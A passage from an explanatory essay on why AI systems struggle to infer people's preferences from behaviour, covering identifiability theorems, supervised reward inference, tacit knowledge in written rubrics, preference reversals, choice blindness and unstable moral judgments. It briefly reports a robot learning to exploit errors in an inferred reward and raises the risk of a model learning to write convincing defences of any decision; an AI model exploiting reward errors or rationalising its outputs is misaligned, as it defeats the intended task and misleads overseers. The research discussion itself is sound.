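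*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which assuming Boltzmann rationality when a person had some other bias hurt the inference of their preferences far more than the bias itself did when the program knew about it. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality, instead of accounting for the short-sightedness, mistakenly infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

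Better psychology should therefore help, but it won't remove the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology.

### Adding the missing assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning people's values requires normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. They mean assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The foundation could assume, for example, that the officer wants the projects she funds to succeed, and that people tend to overestimate unfamiliar risks. Her record could then help the foundation estimate how large her error is.

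This is reasonable, and everyone does something like it when they judge a colleague, but the assumption settles the question that the record left open. If the foundation assumed instead that experienced officers judge risk well, it would conclude from the same record that she dislikes new organisations. The foundation can't use her past decisions to choose between these assumptions.

Asking people what counts as rational only partly helps. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's judgments of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. So the officer's own view of whether she is too cautious is useful evidence, but it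 might have been different if the foundation had asked differently.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can narrow down their values further. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she was estimating her chances in order to win or to lose. The reader would first need to know which part of the procedure represents "my chance of winning", and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. The officer's notes are a more practical source of evidence about her reasoning. If she keeps writing "too risky", that is evidence that she is cautious, provided she records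 her real reasons.

An analyst can also avoid choosing between explanations by keeping every reward function that fits the behaviour and taking the action whose worst possible loss is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With the two explanations in the table, funding a new organisation loses 1.6 if the officer dislikes new organisations, while rejecting one loses 4 if she is too cautious, so the system should fund it. The method depends on having a short list of explanations. If the list includes every reward function that some planner could make fit, the worst possible loss is very large for every action. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that even the safest choice sometimes risks too large a loss, and that the system then needs more evidence or has to accept weaker guarantees.

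### Learning from cases where the reward is known

Another reply is to learn the connection between behaviour and reward from examples, so that nobody has to specify how the behaviour came about. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on many tasks whose reward functions are already known. For each task, the network receives some recorded behaviour and a sample of situations labelled with their true rewards, and it learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour. Given new behaviour, it predicts how rewarding any situation would be, and a second program learns to act on those predictions.

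Schwarzer and colleagues mostly used 1,280 simulated robot tasks, with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 labelled situations for each. In the hardest test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the examples showed an arm only reaching towards the goal, never picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means the object ended no closer than it started and 1 means it reached the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate behaviour scored 0 or less. In a separate test on simulated decision-makers with various types of bias, the method recovered nearly all of the available reward for every type.

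Its failures mostly came from gaps in the data. When the labelled situations left out places that the robot later explored, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the robot learned to exploit the error. The method also needed a lot of data for the harder task. When Schwarzer and colleagues cut the training set to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each, the score in a version with deliberately misleading demonstrations fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

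They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training behaviour. The guarantee would not apply if the foundation trained such a system on bold grants officers and then used it on a cautious one.

The harder problem is getting the labels. Schwarzer and colleagues could read the true rewards from the simulator, but nobody knows any grants officer's values for certain. If the foundation used officers' own accounts of their values as labels, the system would learn to predict those accounts. Even correct labels would not resolve ambiguous behaviour. Suppose half of the training officers who rejected every new organisation disliked new organisations, and the other half were too cautious. The best possible prediction for a new officer with the same record would be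 the average of the two reward functions, which describes neither kind of officer.

### Intervening to separate bias from preference

The foundation could change the officer's situation and see how she responds, instead of waiting for more decisions. It could promise to cover any loss on grants to new organisations. If fear of failure stops her from funding them, she should start funding some. If she dislikes new organisations, the promise should make less difference.

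*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when interventions like this work. In its simulations, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown chance of success, and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results. Some users have a fixed bias that makes them misperceive a certain share of outcomes. For example, someone who mistakes half of all failures for successes will see an option that succeeds 40% of the time as succeeding 70% of the time, and will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no observer can distinguish these users by their choices alone. In their tests, every classifier scored 50%, the same as guessing.

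They then let the observer force an option to fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on that option, but a user with confirmation bias, who discounts results that contradict what they already believe, keeps choosing it. The observer could separate the two kinds of user almost completely after 16 rounds if it could also dictate the user's choice, and after 27 if it could not. But forced failures don't expose every bias. A user who sometimes mistakes successes for failures, but never the reverse, still sees a forced failure as a failure, and so remains indistinguishable from an unbiased user in a world where options succeed less often.

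The tests involved no human users, and Biechy and colleagues think sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real people. They also say researchers should not fabricate outcomes. A promise to cover losses avoids both objections, because it is real and the officer knows about it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation, including those an intervention would create, so interventions don't refute it. If the officer ignores the promise, for example, she may dislike new organisations, or she may be too cautious to trust the promise. Interventions are useful when the analyst has already narrowed the possibilities to a few and knows how each kind of person would respond. Practical problems often fit this description, but the analyst still needs a source for those assumptions.

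### Prediction without values

The theorem may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the officer's decisions, since it assumes an analyst who can already predict everything she does. Rawat and Rust note that imitation learning, which maps situations directly to actions, doesn't need to assume that the person is rational. A digital twin could match her held-out decisions perfectly whether she dislikes new organisations or is too cautious.

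This reply is correct as long as the new decisions resemble the old ones. But real records cover only a small part of a person's policy, and the two explanations give different predictions once the foundation promises to cover losses. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the problem remains even if the agent always makes the choice it believes is best, when the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve but not how it thinks the world works.

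In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure affects the outcome. An observer has complete data on how each treatment turns out. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that the system might have learned, both of which match the existing data exactly. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose, because the data don't show which model it learned.

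For some other changes, the data rule out at least one choice. A prediction's reliability therefore depends on how much has changed since the record was made, and a high score on held-out decisions from the same period provides little evidence of how reliable predictions will be after a change.

### Whether language models already have the assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Language models learn from text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another, so they may have picked up many of the same assumptions. If so, a model given the officer's record might supply the assumptions that the record lacks.

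This would probably be enough to rule out the absurd explanations. People rarely write about colleagues as if they wanted the opposite of everything they chose, so a model trained on such writing is unlikely to propose that. This is less likely to be enough to choose between dislike and excessive caution. People who knew the officer could disagree about which it was, and a model trained on what people write would have learned both views. It might also favour the explanation most common for people in her position, or in the culture that produced most of its training text, when she is an exception.

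Biechy and colleagues provide limited evidence by using a language model as the observer in their simulations. With interventions, the model ranked users well by how likely they were to be biased. At its best, it had a 92% chance of ranking a randomly chosen biased user above a randomly chosen unbiased one. It was less accurate at classifying individual users as biased or unbiased, because its confidence was poorly calibrated. Language models also showed limitations of their own that resembled confirmation bias. The experiment tested whether a model could recognise one bias that the researchers had defined and built into simulated users. Deciding whether a real person's habit is a bias or a value is a different task, and scoring a model on it would first require people to agree on the right answer.

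## The case that part of a preference cannot be put into words

Even if the foundation knew which of the grants officer's habits reflected her values, it might not be able to write those values down. She may recognise a good application but be unable to explain fully what makes it good. Asking her better questions would then help only up to a point.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is that we can recognize an acquaintance's face at a glance, but any description we give would usually fit millions of other people. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) mentions that the British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and that even this likeness was only one clue among others.

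He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to the face by relying on its features, without attending to the features themselves. We can describe what we attend to, but are often unsure or unaware of what we only rely on. In one experiment he cites, researchers showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon expected a shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones.

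Someone might still be able to supply the missing description. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that people can readily notice such cues once someone points them out. But people had the knowledge before anyone described it, and a description still leaves the learner something to work out. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease and still not recognise it in a patient. Similarly, the officer could tell a new colleague to look for clear budgets, but the colleague would still have to learn which budgets the officer would call clear.

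The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what you need to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but he can't foresee how anyone would do so for the third. For example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how imperfect a loaf may be depends on what other people accept.

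The traveller who forgot to rule out long layovers had a relational preference. The officer's sense of what makes a plan credible is more likely to be collective, because she learned it over years among charities and other funders.

Some philosophers doubt that collective tacit knowledge exists. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that a group knows anything. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects instead that Collins doesn't clearly distinguish knowledge from what it is about. For example, a physicist's equation for balancing a bicycle describes what a cyclist does rather than what the cyclist knows.

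### What written standards can carry

The question matters for AI because developers increasingly train models on written standards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's output, such as by running tests on its code. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model grades the output against a rubric (a list of criteria) or a constitution (a written statement of principles). These standards can include only what someone has managed to put into words, and the same is true of a summary of a user's preferences in a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead trains a model on people's choices, so the model could in principle learn a preference that nobody has stated.

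Spangher and colleagues compare these approaches by asking how well each can predict what people liked. They collected 2.8 million texts, with records of 317 million judgments, from software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Nobody made these judgments for the study. Some are verdicts by gatekeepers, such as a conference accepting a paper. Others are selections by experts, such as prizes, or the votes of a crowd, such as upvotes and citations. (Only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, and nearly all the rest are totals of votes and other engagement.)

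The collection supports 42 prediction tasks, and the researchers built up to three predictors for each:

- **V** uses only programs. For a proposed change to some software, a program can check whether tests that used to pass now fail.
- **VA** adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each text. One criterion for software asks whether the author explains what changed and why, and one for stories asks whether the sentences read smoothly aloud.
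- **VAT** is a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. The researchers trained one version on the text alone and another that also received the criterion scores, and used whichever did better.

They score each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of .5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two gaps are then:

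verifiability gap = AUC(VA) − AUC(V)

articulability gap = AUC(VAT) − AUC(VA)

On a Reddit forum for short stories, a model using only criteria that a program can check (V) predicted upvotes with an AUC of .609. Adding criteria that people can state but a program cannot check (VA) raised the AUC to .665, and adding what a model can learn from examples (VAT) raised it to .792. The first increase, .056, is the verifiability gap, and the second, .127, is the articulability gap. Since VAT is .292 above chance, the written criteria do not capture about 43% of the preference that the best model could predict.

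### Finding the criteria and removing false cues

A careless search for criteria would produce an articulability gap by itself, so Spangher and colleagues put much of their work into the search. They ran four discovery programs. One gives a language model some texts with their outcomes and prompts it to propose criteria, then prompts it again with the cases those criteria get wrong. Another uses a neural network to find recurring features that predict success, and prompts a language model to describe what the texts with each feature have in common. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. The researchers turned each proposal into both a program and a written instruction, and revised both versions until they stopped improving.

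VAT could also depend on cues unrelated to quality. If horror prompts attract more upvotes and also more first-person stories, a model may learn to reward the word "I". To find such cues, the researchers scrambled texts to see whether a model could still predict the outcome, checked whether a cue still predicted the outcome among texts of the same type, and asked a language model whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or its circumstances. They then deleted cues such as signatures and web links and, where a cue was very common, compared texts that matched on it. They used regression to subtract the influence of the remaining cues from the model's score.

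For story upvotes, subtracting 70 such variables lowers VAT from .792 to .737, still well above the .665 for written criteria. But in ten of the thirteen tasks where the researchers report this test, VAT fell to the level of the written criteria or below it. They consider those ten results uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality. A longer story, for example, can also be a better one. That is a fair point, but the gaps they report by domain use the scores before subtraction, so many of those gaps are less certain than they appear. The evidence is strongest for story upvotes and paper citations.

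### Estimating what the search missed

No search can prove that it has found every criterion. Spangher and colleagues borrow a method called capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. If nearly every fish in the latest catch already carries a tag, there are probably few untagged fish left. For criteria, the bound is:

value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ) + s · v_cap

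Here G is the accuracy that newly found criteria added, and μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. The term s · v_cap allows for s rare criteria worth up to v_cap each, though the published bounds omit it. For upvotes on jokes, the search raised VA from .689 to .721, a gain of .032, and 40% of the last round's proposals were new. Undiscovered criteria should therefore add at most .032 × .4 / .6, or about .02. The articulability gap for jokes is .039, so roughly half of it would remain even if they added that much.

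To test the bound, the researchers cut seven searches short at 30 different points and checked what the later rounds had added. The bound held every time. However, it assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, and it doesn't cover criteria that the search would never propose. The researchers computed a bound for only ten tasks. They mark five gaps, including the one for citations, as unresolved because more searching might still narrow them. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and the researchers acknowledge that such a rubric might capture something the search missed.

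### Where the gaps are largest

VAT has scores for 28 of the 42 tasks. For those tasks, the table gives the share of predictable preference that the written criteria miss, calculated from the reported scores.

| Domain | Tasks | Median share missed | Range | Example | V | VA | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 3 | 39% | 36–42% | Citations | .695 | .724 | .888 |
| Fiction | 5 | 34% | 0–73% | Story upvotes | .609 | .665 | .792 |
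| Humour | 5 | 15% | 4–32% | Joke upvotes | .634 | .721 | .760 |
| Law and policy | 2 | 14% | 12–15% | Agency responds to a public comment | .711 | .791 | .832 |
| Journalism | 4 | 12% | 5–32% | Most-read articles | .672 | .778 | .823 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 9% | 5–26% | Votes on answers | .575 | .640 | .688 |
| Software | 5 | 8% | 0–28% | Code change accepted | .550 | .638 | .692 |

The paper's introduction groups humour with fiction and academia as a less articulable domain, but also calls it highly articulable. The detailed results support the second description. On the median humour task, written criteria capture 85% of the predictable preference, while programs capture only 30%. A language model can recognise a misdirection before a punchline, but it is hard to write a program that does so.

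The 73% in fiction comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four forums. With one model for all four, VA scored .606. When the researchers fitted the same criteria to each forum separately, it scored between .696 and .837. Most of the apparent gap therefore came from the forums giving different weight to criteria everyone could state. Separate models did not close the gap in eight other tasks that the researchers divided by subfield, such as story upvotes by genre, so different weighting does not explain every gap.

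Gaps also tend to be larger when more people contribute to a judgment, with a correlation of .46 across the 28 tasks. Crowd votes have the largest gaps and expert selections the smallest. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but they caution that the number of judges is largely a proxy for the type of decision. Turner's objection also applies here, because a crowd's votes may be hard to put into words either because the crowd shares an unstated standard or because it includes people with different standards, as the four forums did.

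Two people looked for what was common to the texts that VAT had rated highly and VA had not. They mentioned clear writing, surprise endings and novelty. All of these qualities have names, but naming a quality may not be enough to judge it. For example, a rubric can include the question of whether a paper is new, but a judge who hasn't read the rest of the field can't answer it. Giving VA information about how similar papers had fared, without adding any criteria, closed 46% of the gap for citations but none of the gap for joke upvotes.

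### Choosing by the written criteria

A gap in prediction matters more if it changes which text a system would choose. Spangher and colleagues looked at groups of texts from which people had picked a winner, such as several answers to one question. VAT picked the winner more often than VA in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two chose different papers in the citation task, VAT picked the winner 4.4 times as often as VA did. For story upvotes, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.

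The researchers then had language models write new responses to existing prompts, and compared how VA and VAT ranked them. On average, VAT's top-ranked response was at the 70th percentile of VA's ranking, while VA's top-ranked response was only at the 60th percentile of VAT's. Choosing by written criteria therefore lost more of what VAT measures than choosing by VAT lost of what VA measures. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

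In their introduction, the researchers claim that emphasising written criteria loses the unarticulated part of a preference, and that the reverse is not true. Their experiment supports a weaker claim. Choosing by VAT also loses some of what the written criteria reward, though less than is lost in the other direction, since a favourite at the 70th percentile is still well short of the top. Some asymmetry is also expected because VAT captures most of what the criteria measure, while VA can't capture the unarticulated part. No people judged the generated texts, and the researchers left training a model on either standard to future work.

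### Whether better criteria would close the gap

Spangher and colleagues tested whether the gap arose instead because the criteria, or the models applying them, were not good enough. Nothing they tried closed it. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised VA on story upvotes from .607 to .665, and the trend levels off at .668. Rewriting the instructions for each judge model added at most .05, and they estimate that an ideal judge would add at most .031. More elaborate ways of combining the criteria made no difference. Writing new criteria from the texts where the gap was largest didn't close it either.

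So modest improvements of the same kind probably won't be enough. The main judge was Gemma-4-31B, an open model well behind the best models of 2026, so a much stronger judge might still do better than the estimate.

Another experiment in the paper's appendix is stronger evidence against the idea that the part the written criteria miss cannot be put into words. A language model described each story in 60 words without access to its upvote count, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions instead of the stories. With all 76,867 training examples, it scored .771, compared with .802 for a model trained on the stories and .665 for the written criteria. The descriptions therefore recovered about 77% of the story-trained model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller test, plain plot summaries with all praise and criticism removed did almost as well as the original descriptions.

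Most of what the criteria missed in these stories can evidently be put into words, one story at a time. But nobody managed to write a general rule for turning such descriptions into a verdict, so the predictor had to learn that from examples. This is close to Polanyi's point about instructions. The officer might be able to say what she liked about each of 60 applications and still be unable to write a rubric that selects them.

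*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* suggests that a model can sometimes write better general guidance than the expert can. GPT-4o read conversations in which novice and expert tutors replied to a pupil's mistake in mathematics, and wrote out the steps behind the experts' replies. Novices who read these steps came closer to the experts' scores than novices who read three steps that an earlier team had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. This supports Polanyi's claim that experts know more than they can tell, but it also shows that someone else may be able to put more of that knowledge into words. However, the scores came mainly from GPT-4o, which may favour replies based on guidance it wrote. The model's guidance could also be better than the experts' own and still be incomplete.

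### From a field's taste to one person's

Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They have ruled out a number of other explanations for the gap, which is weaker evidence than identifying what fills it. Their model of a judgment also sets individual taste aside:

preference = verifiable part + articulable part + articulability gap + noise and personal preference

The last term covers whatever is peculiar to one judge, and the researchers' checks suggest that it contributes little to the gaps. On two question-and-answer sites, users can offer a bounty and award it to the answer they like best. Giving VA the identity of the user who offered the bounty closed only 5% of the gap on one site and 2% on the other. The gap was also about as large for people whose decisions VAT had never been given.

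Applying the result to the grants officer therefore requires a further argument. She learned what a good application looks like from the same field as other funders, so she has probably absorbed some of their unstated standards. But one person's preferences may be easier to state than a crowd's, because a single judge doesn't mix several sets of criteria. The study's closest example to an individual is the Style Invitational, a humour contest in which a single editor picks the winners. There V scored .596, VA .601 and the best model .624. Written criteria captured about four-fifths of the predictable part of the editor's choices, but that part was very small. The rest of the choices could reflect a taste that is hard to state, or no consistent taste at all.

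A model may also need far more examples than one person can provide. On the two bounty tasks, the researchers could not detect any advantage from VAT with an eighth of the training data, still more than 2,000 answers, after accounting for the written criteria and the false cues. The officer has made only 200 decisions. If part of her preference is tacit, a rubric would leave it out, and a model trained only on her record would probably not learn it either. The foundation could first train a model on many officers' decisions, but that would mainly teach it the taste she shares with them.

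## The case that there is often no settled preference to find

The arguments so far have assumed that the grants officer has settled preferences, even if she can't state them and nobody can infer them. Some psychologists doubt this. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, thinks the research best supports the view that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, like the baseball umpire who says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them". The form of the question also affects which preference people construct.

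If so, a record may contain answers to many different questions with no single preference behind them.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic evidence comes from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic began in the 1960s. For one of them, described in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they went to a Las Vegas casino. Slovic gives a typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

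- **Safer bet:** an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24.
- **Riskier bet:** a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Players first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the two bets about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

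This is called a preference reversal, and it can be expensive. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but values it at 10 chips and the riskier one at 20. Someone could sell her the riskier bet for 20 chips, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 10. She would lose 10 chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic took money from some players in this way.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, attribute the pattern to how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually not far enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

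The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed new experiments to deal with them, but the reversals persisted. Later research that Slovic describes found the same reversals without any gambling. When offered either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

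Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that overpricing the riskier bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of reversals. Slovic points out that "overpricing" here means only that the price disagrees with the choice. It doesn't show that people have a true preference, which choices reveal and prices distort. An analyst who decides to trust the choices is making the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said cannot be derived from behaviour.

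Repeating a question may not reveal that a person has no settled preference. In an interview transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. Yet he had bid 400 points for it each time, and 500, 650 and 550 points for the riskier one. A model could predict all his choices and come close on all his bids, but those predictions still wouldn't establish which bet he preferred.

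The officer's record could contain the same kind of conflict. Slovic and his colleagues found evidence that people give a cue more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer, as when a prize and a price are both in dollars. If the foundation asks her how much money to give each applicant, she may give more weight to the size of the budget than when it asks which of two applicants to fund. Her cue weights would then differ between the two tasks, and neither set would be a mistake in the analysis.

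### Giving reasons for a choice someone didn't make

People's explanations can also depend on what they believe they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Three times, he used a hidden card to hand them the face they had rejected instead.

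Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they mentioned later, they detected no more than 26%. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants praised a feature found only in the face they hadn't chosen. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

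Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it for jam and tea, with people detecting no more than a third of the swaps. The original choices need not have been arbitrary, since a person can have a real preference and still assume that the photograph they were handed is the one they chose. But the experiments show that a detailed reason, confidently given, is weak evidence of what led to a choice.

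This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's choices between pairs of model responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the experiment on this task. Fifty people compared AI responses, and on four trials each, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

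These people were judging unfamiliar text with nothing at stake, and they could no longer see the two responses side by side. The officer would probably be harder to fool about an application she had spent an hour reading. Still, a model trained on her written justifications might learn to write a convincing defence of whatever decision it produced.

The foundation can check some of her reasons against the rest of the record. If she says she refused an application because of a weak budget, she should usually refuse similar applications with weak budgets. Wu also suggests asking people to state their criteria before they commit to a choice, so that they can't fit the criteria to the outcome.

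### Asking who should receive a kidney, again and again

People might be steadier about something more serious than bets and photographs. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University, tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They held up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, including six that appeared every time with the patients and their details in a different order.

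The larger of two studies analyzed answers from 52 people. In the three easy repeated cases, nearly everyone chose the same patient, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three repeated cases were controversial, and people departed from their usual answers 12 to 14% of the time. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated case.

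People look steadier when measured by how often they depart from their usual answer than when measured by a retest ceiling. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over the answers that differed from their usual choice. Their answers were least stable when a model of their other decisions gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people may have been indifferent, in which case choosing differently on different days would be consistent with their preferences. But close cases are also where an analyst can learn most about the point at which a person switches from favoring one patient to favoring the other.

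Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than each other, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves drew on one session each and so contained more error. Even for a perfectly consistent rule, models fitted to single sessions agreed with each other only 89% of the time.

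In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the case, people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time on average. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to each session. Models trained on each person's choices erred 16 percentage points more often for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. Predictions for the less stable group also tended to get worse over time.

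People with more stable answers relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, even over several sessions.

### What people said while they were deciding

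In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people as they worked through three such cases. Many did not decide by adding up weighted factors. Half used thresholds or something similar. For example, one participant cared whether a patient had children but not whether the patient had one or two, because the suffering would be enormous either way. Another first compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those were close. Some thought dependents mattered only if they were young.

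A simple preference model misses all of this, but these rules could still be settled, if complicated, preferences. Given enough decisions, an analyst could add thresholds and combinations of cues to the model. While explaining themselves, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant, which is better evidence that people construct preferences as they go. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change those judgments.

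Many participants said that weighting the facts came closest to what they had been doing, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. They may have had exact weights that they couldn't report, as Polanyi might expect, or they may have had no exact weights. The interviews don't show which.

### Preferences that come from values and roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, presents a philosophical version of this view. In its account, a person making a decision first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as fairness and need, then tries to weigh the results against each other, and finally acts. The preference comes from the weighing, which depends on the context and can fail.

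When it fails, the person has an incomplete preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Improving one option slightly can help show whether someone is indifferent or can't compare the options. If the officer were exactly indifferent between a hospice and a youth orchestra, an extra £100 of matched funding for the hospice should make her choose it. If she can't compare them, the £100 will probably change nothing.

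A reward function can't represent this, because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. The foundation's files can't represent it either if they contain only approvals and refusals. A model fitted to those files will rank the hospice and the orchestra anyway. If the foundation relies on that model, it will consistently favour one of them based on a preference the officer never formed.

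Preferences also depend on the role a person is in. The officer might give her own money to the hospice that cared for her father, but think it wrong to favour that hospice at work. A digital twin trained on both her bank statements and her work decisions could easily confuse her personal preferences with her professional ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think learning from preferences is reasonable for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. For a general assistant, they propose aiming for the standards of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant would still learn its user's preferences, but would be wary of applying them in a new context, and would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what those standards are, and say society will have to decide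 them collectively.

### How far the instability goes

All this evidence is compatible with people having many settled preferences. Answers to the easy kidney cases were almost perfectly stable. People also give mostly the same answers when they retake general surveys a couple of weeks later, and they differ from one another in lasting ways when they rate AI responses. Instability occurs mainly in close decisions, and most of the officer's 200 decisions may not have been close.

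A person's answers can also vary from day to day while their average stays the same. Suppose she would fund a borderline application on 60% of the days she might read it. Nobody can reliably predict her decision on a particular day, but the 60% may stay the same from month to month, and a model can learn it. In the study of 404 people, 55 gave answers that were in the less stable half, while the models fitted to those answers were in the more stable half, which fits this description. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* also reports that models of individuals predicted kidney choices better than models of groups, so a model could learn something specific to each person even though their answers changed.

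Averaging works for inconsistency that has no pattern, but not for preference reversals, because the method of asking pushes the answer the same way each time. On average, the student's choices favour one bet and his bids favour the other.

Some experiments eliminated reversals by using markets in which people made repeated decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. People may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned to want something consistent. Either way, by the end they had a consistent preference that an AI system could have learned. But the officer rarely gets such feedback, because nobody finds out what a rejected project would have achieved.

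### Asking people and letting them revise

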